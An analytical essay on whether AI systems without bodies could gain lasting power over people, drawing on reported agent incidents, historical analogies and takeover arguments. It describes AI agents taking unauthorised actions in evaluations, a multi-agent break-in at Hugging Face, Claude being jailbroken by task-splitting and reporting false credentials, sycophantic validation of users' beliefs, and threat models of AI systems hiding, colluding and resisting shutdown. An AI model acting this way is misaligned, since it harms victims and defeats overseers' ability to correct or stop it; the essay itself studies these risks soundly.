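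The agents' task was to solve the challenge. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and AISI had not thought it necessary to tell them not to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

Because AISI reports how many runs each model had, it is possible to work out rates.

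| Model | Runs | Runs with an unauthorised action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The rate for Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, probably makes the behaviour look more widespread than it was. One agent left public offers to work together and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to that one line of activity, so the nine runs were not nine separate decisions to break the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

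Unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, who had no particular reason for suspicion and little to lose, the maintainer had the job of looking for bad code and the authority to say no. That is closer to the position of somebody deciding whether to switch an AI system off, and here the AI system failed. But this is only one refusal, and an agent that can contact a thousand maintainers needs only one who is tired or in a hurry. AISI also describes the margin in several of its cases as narrow.

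### Incidents that became public late

The public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from the company itself, and of the GitHub case from AISI. Other incidents were disclosed less willingly. According to Fortune (2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, in events much like those that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees to do so.

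A count of known incidents is therefore a minimum, and it may misrepresent where incidents happen. AI developers keep detailed logs of what their agents do, so they can reconstruct an attack. A small firm whose agent misbehaved might never notice, or might mistake the misbehavior for an ordinary fault.

### A campaign that people directed

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes hacking by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. People chose the targets, which were about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group attacked them using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and stole data after getting into a small number of them.

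Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Claude sometimes slowed the group down by claiming to have found login details that did not work, or by reporting public information as secret. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, closed the accounts and warned the victims over the following ten days.

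The hackers had to deceive Claude to get its help. They split the attack into small, innocent-looking jobs and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company.

Claude did far more of the work here than the people did, but the people clearly held the power. They decided whom to attack and what to take, and they could have called off the attack. The agents at Hugging Face also did nearly all of the work, but the people who had started them did not want the attack. Whether anybody behind an AI system chose the victim is a better guide to who holds the power than the share of the work the system does.

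The campaign is good evidence that AI agents can carry out much of a real attack against real defences, which the cyber ranges could not establish. But the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that the company had not published the technical details needed to check it.

### The protests over GPT-4o

Unlike the earlier cases, this one involved people's attachment to an AI system. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Many users were angry, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and they soon did.

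There is no good evidence that GPT-4o tried to stop OpenAI from switching it off, though people sometimes tell the story that way. Its users wanted it back and protested together, so they were the ones with power over OpenAI, in Arendt's sense. GPT-4o was lucky, in Barry's sense, because it got the outcome that a system trying to stay in use would have aimed for, without making any such attempt. A future system that did try could draw on the same attachment from users. French and Raven would call power based on that attachment referent power.

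OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o at the end of January 2026, announcing that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of users, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Users protested again and thousands signed a petition, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

Users' attachment therefore delayed the removal by about six months but did not prevent it. The company gave in when many customers complained that they had received no warning, but not after most of them had stopped using GPT-4o. The two episodes reflect one company's commercial judgement as much as the strength of people's feelings. They are also weak evidence of how typical such feelings are, because users who did not care about GPT-4o had no reason to write about it.

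### AI agents that hire people

An AI agent can also get people to do physical work by hiring them. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. It could ask Andon Labs' staff to fill the shelves for an hourly fee.

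The AI agent ran the shop poorly. Anthropic's employees talked it into discounts, and the shop lost money. At one point the agent said it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, but it had no body and relied on people to stock the shelves.

In 2026, Andon Labs put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised jobs online, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two people to work there. Andon Labs was their formal employer and guaranteed their pay.

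This arrangement fits at least two of French and Raven's bases of power. Luna had reward power because the staff could expect it to affect their working lives, and legitimate power because Andon Labs had told them that it was in charge. Luna held this power even though Andon Labs could overrule it at any time, just as a shop manager has power over the staff even though the owner can overrule the manager.

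Andon Labs' guarantee is a bigger reason for caution, because the workers were relying on a company with a bank account and a legal identity to pay them. Their willingness to take the job shows little about whether they would have trusted the agent alone. A closely watched demonstration with two workers also can't show how employees would react to an instruction they thought was wrong. The case does show that an agent can recruit people for lasting physical work when a company backs it, and hackers or fraudsters could back an agent too.

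### Users who hand over their judgement

The best evidence about ordinary conversations comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and two universities. They used an AI system to examine about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025, looking for any that might distort a person's view of reality, lead them to value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act in ways that did not fit their values. The table gives the rate of severe cases and the number of conversations that it implies.

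| What the conversation might distort | Severe cases | Implied number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. In a typical case involving action, a user asked Claude what to say to a partner or relative, and Claude wrote a complete message to send. In cases involving beliefs about reality, Claude often told users that their suspicions were right, for example that other people were conspiring against them.

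These users asked Claude to decide, often repeatedly, and it did so, usually without trying to steer them. These cases are hard to place in most theories of power. Claude affected what the users did, which is enough to count as power for Dahl, but nobody seems to have intended the particular effect, so Russell and Forst would not count it. Someone used to sending whatever Claude writes would still be easy to influence if the model, or the company behind it, later had an aim.

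Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a risk of distortion than to others. When there were signs that they had acted on Claude's words or moral verdicts, their ratings fell below the usual level, and some expressed regret, for instance because a message had not sounded like them. Ratings stayed high when users had adopted false beliefs, as one would expect, since people who know that a belief is false no longer hold it. A developer who trained a model to earn good ratings could therefore make distortion worse without meaning to.

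Unlike the incident reports, this study has a known total, so we can calculate how often something happened. But the rates are per conversation, not per person. Severe cases involving reality are almost certainly not spread evenly among users. A person in a crisis might account for dozens of them, while most users have none. If they were spread evenly, at a rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations, somebody who has ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, would have a 1 − (1 − 1/1,300)⁵²⁰, or about 33%, chance of having at least one in a year.

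The researchers also measured mostly the potential for distortion. They could not see whether users sent the message or left the partner unless the users came back and mentioned it. An AI system classified the conversations, so some of the rarer cases may be mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 10,000, it would add about 150 false cases in 1.5 million, which would barely change the count for beliefs about reality but would make up more than half of the 250 cases for actions.

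## What history shows about power exercised without physical strength

People have exercised power without using their own physical strength for thousands of years, while the record of AI agents outside the laboratory goes back only a year or two. History can therefore show what such power has depended on and how it has ended.

### Rulers and the people who obey them

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552, the French judge Étienne de La Boétie asks how one man can oppress a million. He answers that a tyrant has two eyes and two hands like anybody else, and is often weaker than the people he rules, but they do his spying and beating for him. La Boétie concludes that they can bring him down without fighting if they stop supporting him.

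La Boétie thought people obey partly out of habit, because those who grow up under a tyrant have never known anything else, and partly because of how the tyrant's supporters are organised. Five or six people influence the tyrant directly, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand profit under the six hundred. A tyrant therefore has to win over only a handful of people directly. He also has the most reason to fear that handful, since Roman emperors' guards killed more emperors than they saved.

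In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that government must rest on opinion, because the governed always have more force than those who govern them. An emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume denied that a ruler's power could originate in fear, because one man's bodily force reaches only a few people. Any further power he has depends on what people think of him, or on what they presume others think. For example, a soldier who wants to disobey may still fire if he expects his comrades to shoot him for refusing.

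Gene Sharp's *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) turned this idea into a guide for resistance movements. It lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who help, their skills, habits of obedience and shared beliefs, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, so if enough officials, workers, police and soldiers stop cooperating for long enough, the ruler loses power.

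If the everyday objection to AI power is that a holder of power must be able to lift or strike things, it is refuted by the argument that rulers have power because people obey them. But this kind of power still requires bodies, since La Boétie's tyrant relies on thousands of other people's arms.

A ruler can hold power without being visible. La Boétie says that the Assyrian kings rarely appeared in public, and their subjects obeyed more readily because they hardly knew whether they had a master. Those kings still had courtiers who had met them and could pass on their orders.

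Obedience to someone is also weak evidence that he holds the power. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was nine months old. People obeyed orders given in his name, but a council of nobles decided on them. Similarly, if everyone follows an AI system's recommendations because management insists on it, management could be the one holding the power.

### What happens when people stop obeying

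The same argument implies that power resting on obedience ends when people stop obeying. Sharp adds that the refusal has to be widespread and organised, and has to continue under punishment, because a united government can deal with isolated people one by one.

Those conditions are hard to meet. Since 2010, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and 8% of violent ones have succeeded, according to figures from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth in Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*. Chenoweth suggests in Waging Nonviolence (2017) that governments have become better at keeping elites loyal and at infiltrating and dividing their opponents. Even power that rests entirely on obedience can be very hard to end, because each person has to refuse without knowing whether others will.

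Brian Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that Sharp makes consent look too much like an individual choice. Pay or status may divide workers, or they may benefit from the system that oppresses them. In a bureaucracy, nearly everyone has both superiors and subordinates, so it is hard to say who the ruler is. Technology also affects resistance, since people who can feed and shelter themselves without outside help can refuse to obey more easily, and telephones help them organise more than television does.

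Martin's point about technology applies to AI systems. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can stop more easily than a citizen can stop cooperating with a government. But a hospital that can't schedule operations without its software is much less free to stop using it, even if every doctor there dislikes it.

Opinion also limits what a ruler can demand. Hume observes that a sultan could take any individual's life or fortune but could not impose a new tax, while a French king could tax as he pleased but would find it dangerous to attack individuals. Trust in an AI system may be just as uneven, since a clerk who accepts its advice on invoices without question may ignore its advice on her marriage.

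### Orders from a prison cell

*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* compares AI systems on their owners' servers with crime bosses who ran their gangs from prison. In May 2006, imprisoned leaders of the Primeiro Comando da Capital, a Brazilian gang, organised attacks across the state of São Paulo just by talking to people on smuggled mobile phones. Inmates rioted in more than 70 prisons, and gang members outside killed dozens of police officers and guards.

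People acted on those calls because the leaders had reputations, loyal followers, and others outside who could punish disobedience. AI systems have these things to very different degrees.

A boss's reputation is valuable because people remember what happened to the last person who cheated him. An AI agent can't easily build such a reputation, because it may be one of thousands of copies, and someone who gets a message from it often can't tell which program sent it, or whether a program sent it at all. One of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in got round this by using a stolen account that looked well established, but that works only until the owner notices. A well-known model can have a reputation of its own, but so far it is for being helpful or knowledgeable, which leads people to take its advice and gives them no reason to fear it.

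The users who demanded GPT-4o's return were asking a company to restore a product. None of them was taking orders from it, and they risked little by complaining, whereas a gang member risks his freedom. Unlike crime bosses, AI agents have other agents as followers. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading one another's messages, though they could do only what a computer can do.

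AI systems most clearly lack people who can punish others on their behalf. An agent could publish someone's secrets, lock their files, or try to hire someone to commit violence. But paying for a single act would not give the agent an organisation that makes people keep their word. A hired stranger can take the deposit and disappear, while a gang member who did that would have to fear the rest of the gang.

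Even power exercised from prison may depend on physical strength. The Mexican Mafia, a California prison gang, takes a share of what street drug dealers in Los Angeles earn. The political economist David Skarbek explains that dealers pay because they expect to go to prison themselves, where the gang can hurt or protect them. An AI system has no place where it can physically reach people who defied it. The nearest equivalent would be control of a service they can't avoid, such as payroll software.

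Prison guards can confine a crime boss, but they can't read or rewrite his thoughts. The developer of an AI agent can read much of what it writes, retrain the model and delete its copies. However, the boss can be in only one place, so guards have only one person to move to a stricter prison. A program may run as several copies, and shutting down one leaves the others running.

### What Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's grid did

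States have tried to achieve their aims through computers for about two decades, sometimes with physical results. The three best-known cases had these effects.

| Attack | Physical effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–2010 | Probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Permanent for those machines, but Iran replaced them within about a year |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Cut electricity to about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours |
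| Ukraine, December 2016 | Cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity use | About one hour |

Stuxnet was a malicious program, apparently American and Israeli, that changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The plant's controls had no internet connection, so the attack probably depended on a person carrying the program in on a memory stick.

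In Ukraine in 2015, intruders sent infected email attachments to electricity companies and spent at least six months inside their networks. They then took over the operators' computers and opened circuit breakers while the staff watched. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. A year later, a program opened the breakers at a substation near Kyiv. The security company Dragos later found signs that the attackers had also tried and failed to disable safety devices so that restoring power would damage equipment. The United States and Britain blamed Russian military intelligence for the attacks.

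These cases show that commands to computers can break machines and black out a city, but they are much weaker evidence of power over people. Iran produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009, and neither blackout is known to have won Russia a concession from Ukraine.

### Why damage through computers seldom lasts

In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke thinks such disappointing results are to be expected. He says that people who warn about cyberwar list the harm attackers could do without asking what the attackers would gain. Almost any driver could kill a pedestrian at a crossing, but pedestrians still cross in front of cars because drivers would gain nothing by hitting them.

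Gartzke argues that military force can conquer, by taking control of people or territory, or compel, by making someone give in to avoid further harm. Cyberattacks are a poor way to do either.

Cyberattacks can't conquer, because most of the damage they do is temporary. Gartzke imagines that Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 with bombs that disabled American ships for a few days or weeks instead of sinking them. The attack would have enraged the United States, and Japan would have gained nothing unless its army had been ready to invade before the ships recovered. A cyberattack is similarly useful only to someone who can exploit the confusion by other means. Russia did this in 2008, when cyberattacks on Georgian websites accompanied its invasion.

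Compelling people fails for a different reason. A government that threatens to switch off another country's phones has to prove that it can, but in doing so it reveals which weakness the target needs to repair. Gartzke calls such weapons "use and lose". Knowing that stealth aircraft exist, by contrast, doesn't help an enemy shoot them down. Staying anonymous creates a further problem, because nobody can surrender to an unknown attacker or trust it to stop.

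Ransomware is a serious exception to Gartzke's argument. In May 2021 criminals locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days and paid about $4.4 million. The criminals had no army, and revealing their attack didn't weaken their threat, because they had already done the harm and were offering to undo it. The argument is therefore too strong if it covers every kind of coercion. It is more convincing about lasting gains, since the FBI soon recovered most of the bitcoin ransom and the group announced that it was disbanding.

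Gartzke expects attacks through computers mostly to help countries that are already strong, because they can follow up an attack and deter retaliation. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Jon Lindsay (2013) draws a similar lesson from the Stuxnet attack on Iran. He argues that the complexity of building the weapon made attacking harder, and defending easier, than people generally assumed. He also argues that such attacks are most attractive when deterrence works. On that view, states that could have bombed Iran used Stuxnet instead.

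Lindsay later gave less weight to Stuxnet as a single operation. The announcement of his talk at the Hertie School describes it as one part of two decades of discreet campaigns. If that is right, how long one batch of centrifuges stayed broken is a poor measure of what the attackers gained, because years of spying and small disruptions could add up even if no single attack was decisive.

### Speed, intensity and control

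In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Lennart Maschmeyer (2021) gives a different explanation for the limits of cyber operations. He classes them as subversion because they secretly exploit a system and turn it against its owner, much as a spy recruits an official to work against their own government. An operation can be fast, have intense effects, or stay under the attacker's control, but improving one of these usually worsens the other two.

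Subversion takes time because an attacker has to learn how a system works and where it is weak. Hurrying or seeking larger effects makes mistakes and discovery more likely. A victim that discovers the operation can cancel the stolen passwords, fix the weakness and remove the attacker's program, as Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare.

The Ukrainian blackouts fit this pattern, since they took months to prepare and lasted only a few hours. So does NotPetya, a program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017. It spread fast and did enormous damage, but it also hit companies around the world, including some in Russia. Maschmeyer examined five major Russian operations against Ukraine and concluded that such operations have only modest strategic value.

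Healey (2022) thinks the theory ignores several important factors. In their exchange, Maschmeyer (2022) adds that cyber operations tend to work less well the more important and urgent the goal is. If so, they would be poorly suited to an AI system trying to stop people from switching it off, since few goals are more urgent. But five operations by one country are a small sample, and they all took place before AI agents could do much of the work.

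### Nye's case for power without force

Joseph Nye, the American political scientist who coined the term "soft power", gave the best-known contrary view. He defined soft power as getting what one wants through attraction instead of threats or payments. A country has soft power if foreigners admire its culture or think its policies are fair. In *Cyber Power* (2010), he also treated the use of computer networks as a form of power, with hard and soft versions. A government can shut down an enemy's network, and a campaign group can use the internet to win supporters. In a passage that Gartzke quotes, Nye warns that large states' dependence on complex computer systems creates weaknesses that non-state groups can exploit.

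Nye and Gartzke partly answer different questions, so someone can agree with both. Gartzke asks whether attacks through computers can do what armies do, and Nye asks whether such attacks can change what other people do. Kello (2013), in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, criticises Gartzke's framing more directly, arguing that the important harms fall somewhere between war and peace.

Russian military intelligence caused such harm in 2016 when it stole emails from the Democratic National Committee. Their publication embarrassed Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign for months. No physical force followed, nothing stopped working, and changing a password could not repair the damage, because voters had already read the emails. Gartzke himself regards spying and the exposure of secrets as the most likely way for the internet to transform political conflict. Nobody knows how many votes the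 emails changed, so the case shows a way to gain power over an election but not how much power Russia gained.

Soft power fits AI systems better than cyberwar does in one respect, because people already like and consult these systems. But soft power is harder to direct. People who admire American films may still oppose an American war. If millions of people trust a chatbot, the company that trains it, or the country where that company is based, may benefit from that trust more than the chatbot does.

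### Which limits depend on scarce human labour

Gartzke, Lindsay and Maschmeyer wrote about attacks that people had to prepare. Some of the limits they describe exist because such attacks take a lot of skilled human work, and an AI system without a body could loosen those limits.

Studying a target on AISI's best-defended range now takes an attacker hours instead of months, at least when nobody is actively defending it. Even before AI agents, institutions caused some of the delay. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command's inherited culture of patient intelligence gathering, not the technology, makes it take weeks or months over operations that could take hours. Cheaper labour helps less when the attacker needs to know how a particular machine behaves. The makers of Stuxnet reportedly tested it on real centrifuges, and reading could not have replaced those tests.

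The "use and lose" problem also depends on labour, because it matters only if weaknesses are hard to find. Gartzke allows that a strong state can "reveal and replace" them, using one to prove its ability while keeping others in reserve. An AI system that found new weaknesses easily could do the same. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair those weaknesses first, so whoever is quicker has the advantage. Large organisations are often slow to install repairs.

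Attacks that are easy to repeat might even make temporary damage last. Suppose each attack causes a six-hour blackout, like the longest in Ukraine in 2015. People would be without power 0.8% of the time if the attacks came every 30 days, and 25% of the time if they came every day. The attacker would need a new way in whenever engineers closed the last one, and engineers in an old grid like Ukraine's could disconnect the computers and work the switches by hand. That would be harder in a grid with fewer hand-operated switches or fewer people who knew how to use them.

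Other limits have little to do with labour. An attacker that nobody can identify will still have trouble making demands, even if its attacks take little labour. Being identified may be worse for an AI system than for a state, because people would then know which computers to switch off. Adding more agents does not make secrecy easier either, since a thousand intruders leave more traces than one.

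The most important limit of this kind is that an attack needs to be followed up. An AI system that blacked out a city would still have no police to send in and no officials to run it, and could get them only from people who already had them. This fits Gartzke's prediction that such attacks favour the strong. In the near term, cheaper attacks therefore seem more likely to increase the power of governments that already have armies than to give AI systems power of their own.

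### Where the comparisons with people and states fail

The rulers, prisoners and states in these comparisons were all people or groups of people. Hume says that people obey partly because they think a ruler has a right to power, and that "antiquity always begets the opinion of right". An AI system has no long history of rule to create that opinion, and no legal right to own the money it might use to buy help. It could have a right to give orders only if people granted it one, as Andon Labs did when it put an agent in charge of its shop.

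Sharp argues that the more detailed a ruler's control is, the more help it requires. A human ruler who wants to read everybody's letters needs thousands of clerks, who can refuse. An AI system could read the letters itself, so it would need less human help with the work for which clerks have most often been indispensable. It would still need technicians to look after its hardware.

An AI system may depend on far fewer people than any king did. If it runs in a single data centre, one technician may be able to stop it without organising others or waiting for them to refuse. But the system would also have fewer people to win over if it tried to keep running, and La Boétie thought five or six people were enough for a tyrant.

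## Whether influence could become lasting control over people

The case that an AI system could get lasting control over people has three steps:

1. An AI system that can influence people and operate computers can get money, human helpers and computing capacity.
2. With these, it can reach a position in which people can no longer switch it off.
3. From that position, it can get physical means, such as robots, factories or weapons, that are strong enough to control people.

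Whether AI systems would take these steps is a separate question from whether they could. Holden Karnofsky, in his Cold Takes post, sets motives aside and asks readers to suppose that people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also separates the two questions in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He doubts that training inevitably makes powerful systems seek power. He thinks the usual argument for this wrongly assumes that a model pursues one goal consistently, when real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. He still considers the risk real, because some of the strange behaviour that training produces could be persistent and destructive.

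### One system far more able than any person

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines a system that improves itself until it far exceeds people at all the abilities he calls "cognitive superpowers", which include improving its own design, hacking, manipulating people, making money, planning and inventing weapons. The system then prepares in secret and acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

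This version has three main premises: that a system can reach such ability before rivals or governments catch up, that it can hide its preparations, and that its ability is enough to overcome whatever obstacles it meets. The argument depends most on the last premise, which gets the least support. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay that takes the risk from AI seriously, complains that writers often assert that an advanced system would win without explaining how.

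One reason they give so little detail is what the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Vingean uncertainty. A spectator can be sure that the Go program AlphaGo will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves, and Yudkowsky thinks the same holds for any contest with a much more intelligent opponent. But people trust AlphaGo because it has a record of winning a game with fixed rules. Since no system has a record of taking over countries, anyone who assumes that a superintelligent system always finds a way is assuming most of the conclusion. Nintil also points out that an advanced AI system in a small data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could do nothing of interest. It becomes dangerous only in a society where people do business online and rent out computers to customers they hardly know.

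### Very many systems about as able as people

Karnofsky thinks the danger would remain even if AI systems were no more capable than people, because there could be so many of them. He takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Suppose that training the first system able to do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing that went into training would then be enough to run one copy for

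10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years.

If the training took a year, the same computers could afterwards run about 317 million copies at once, equal to about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people. The copies could earn money to rent more computers. The number of copies depends heavily on guesses. If each copy needed ten times as much computing to run, there would be 32 million. However, Karnofsky says that Cotra's central estimates for training and running, taken together, would give more copies than his example.

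Karnofsky compares a large population of AI systems to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those people, and so about the AI systems too.

The comparison gives good reason to think that an opponent without hands on Earth could still be dangerous. But people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, and nobody here could switch them off, whereas AI systems run on computers that people own. The comparison therefore assumes the second step of the argument, which most needs support. Karnofsky accepts that the threat of unplugging would make things harder for the AI systems, and discusses in an appendix how they might get around it.

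Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and thinking ten times as fast as we do. This "country of geniuses" is in a data centre on Earth, unlike Karnofsky's aliens.

| | Bostrom | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of each system | Far beyond any person's | About that of a skilled remote worker |
| Number of systems | One is enough | Hundreds of millions or more |
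| Why people fail to stop them | The system plans better and hides | The systems are numerous, useful and already everywhere |
| Most doubtful premise | Ability can overcome almost any obstacle | The systems side with one another against people |

### From influence to money, helpers and computers

The first step has the most evidence, since an AI agent with a company's backing has already hired shop staff. Karnofsky adds that customers can rent computers without turning up in person, and that human allies could own property on an AI system's behalf. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that a system could get people to help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking.

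These are reasonable arguments that an AI system could get some resources, but they don't show how much it could get. Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run and earns $2, so it can pay for a second copy. If the number of copies doubled every month, a thousand would become more than a billion in 20 months (1,000 × 2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 billion). But every company with a similar model could make the same profit and would try to rent the same computers. Since new chip factories take years to build, the rent would rise until a copy earned little more than it cost.

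In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection. They treat power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that many limits on an AI system's power, unlike those on its intelligence, lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A system that taught itself more chemistry, for example, would still need a laboratory, a permit and time for the experiments to run. Institutions can also be very slow to change. They mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

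The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at who has power now. Physicists don't run the world. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate, which gives him authority. Patel thinks power generally comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate than from clever scheming.

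Both objections seriously weaken Bostrom's version, which depends on intelligence turning into control. They weaken Karnofsky's less, because hundreds of millions of workers could earn money in the ordinary way. A reader who replied to Patel's essay also argued that thousands of nearly identical copies could cooperate without anybody's authority. That may be true, but it would not give the copies authority over people.

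Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also covers two kinds of limit, which influence would affect differently. Influence cannot make a chip factory appear overnight, but it can change the human decisions that permits, loans and bank transfers depend on. The agent that talked the accounts clerk into approving a payment got past an outside limit without improving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that self-improvement alone would not give a system power, but their argument doesn't show that limits made of human decisions would hold against a persuasive system. They write that the limits "are (and should be)" outside, so their claim is partly advice to keep them there.

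They also concede that they may be wrong, especially if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. They think researchers are nowhere close to it. Amodei thinks AI may be only a year or two from building its successors on its own, and that the process has already begun at his company. He knows more than most people about what happens inside an AI developer, but he has a commercial interest in the technology advancing quickly.

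Lasting control would require helpers to stay loyal for years, but most of the persuasive effect in the experiments faded within months. Paying helpers should work better than persuading them, because each payment gives them a new reason to help.

### From resources to safety from shutdown

Karnofsky answers the objection that people could unplug the machines by asserting that a large population of AI systems would probably find some way to protect itself. He suggests, for example, that human allies could provide a site that looks like any other business, a company's own systems could seem to be working for it while pursuing other aims, or a government could protect the systems in return for help. He calls these scenarios speculative. They support the claim that people can't rely on a single method of stopping AI, but not the claim that every method would fail.

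Several of his examples depend on a system staying hidden, which isn't enough for lasting control. OpenAI's agents were free to attack Hugging Face for days in July 2026 because nobody had seen a reason to stop them. A hidden system is also free to act for as long as nobody looks. To have lasting control, it would need to survive after people knew about it and wanted it gone.

Karnofsky suggests deterrence for that stage. The AI systems might acquire enough weapons and human allies that people would hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. But the AI systems get weapons only in the third step of the argument, which depends on their already being safe. If they need weapons to be safe, they would have to build up safety and physical means together, a little at a time, and people would have longer to notice. Deterrence could also make AI systems independent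 without giving them control over people, since a small country that nobody dares to invade doesn't usually rule anybody else.

Dependence on hardware is another obstacle to lasting control. Suppose a system owns 100,000 chips, 10% of those still working fail each year, and it can't buy any more. After ten years it has 100,000 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35,000. It would run out of electricity much sooner if nobody repaired the power lines. Karnofsky answers, in effect, that the system could keep buying what it needs like any other customer. This works while the system is hidden, because an electrician who repairs the supply to a data centre has no reason to ask what runs inside. Once the system is openly hostile, the electrician has a reason to refuse, and the system must pay, frighten or replace thousands of people whose work it needs.

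People would also have AI systems on their side, at least at first. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power among companies and governments wouldn't help if the AI systems shared aims that conflicted with people's and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI systems compared with that of people. This follows if the systems would share such aims and cooperate, but he gives little reason to think they would. He notes that they could email one another, but that shows only that they could make plans together, which rival governments can also do without sharing aims.

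Bales expects that in a world with several competing AI systems, people could ally with some against others. He says even less capable systems under human control would narrow the gap between people and more capable AIs. Hugging Face's staff got this kind of help from an open-weight model, which they used to analyse the attack on them. The attack also offers some evidence for Karnofsky's view, since hundreds of agents joined in after reading one another's messages. But all the agents came from one developer, so the attack shows little about whether rival companies' models would cooperate.

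Karnofsky expects some warning signs before any takeover but doubts that people would act on them in time. He compares the situation to revolutions, in which people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. The comparison shows how a quiet period could mislead people, but it also suggests that a takeover attempt could fail. By Erica Chenoweth's figures, more than nine in ten violent revolutions since 2010 have failed.

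Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of AI systems small would not remove the danger either. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because a single escaped system would find plenty of computers on which to run copies of itself. This is a fair reason not to assume that a slow start is safe, but a system with few copies is also easier to shut down, and governments could make it harder to rent computers anonymously. Nintil argues that the odds in a contest between AI and humanity are not fixed, and that making society more resilient might be easier than making every AI system harmless.

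### From safety to physical means

An AI system that nobody can switch off would still have no body, but it could act through robots, which people may supply without any persuasion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a sufficiently intelligent system could make much better use of the same machines. They add that the longer AI takes to become that intelligent, the more robots there will be for it to take over. AI companies might even put their systems in charge of fleets of robots.

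Karnofsky expects something like this by default, because it would be profitable. AI systems would drive large numbers of cars, run robots and perhaps fly military drones. That would make much of the second and third steps unnecessary. An AI system doesn't have to break into a machine whose owner has already connected it to the system, and switching the system off would also stop the machines.

Robots would also give an AI system the physical force that attackers in the historical cases lacked after they had damaged things through computers. But to do without people, a system would also need machines that could mend power lines, mine metals, run chip factories and repair other robots, and existing robots are a long way from doing all of that. In the meantime, owners can give robots an off switch that works without a network, or refuse to let anyone change the robots' software remotely. These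 precautions cost money and make robots less convenient to use, so it is hard to say how many owners would take them.

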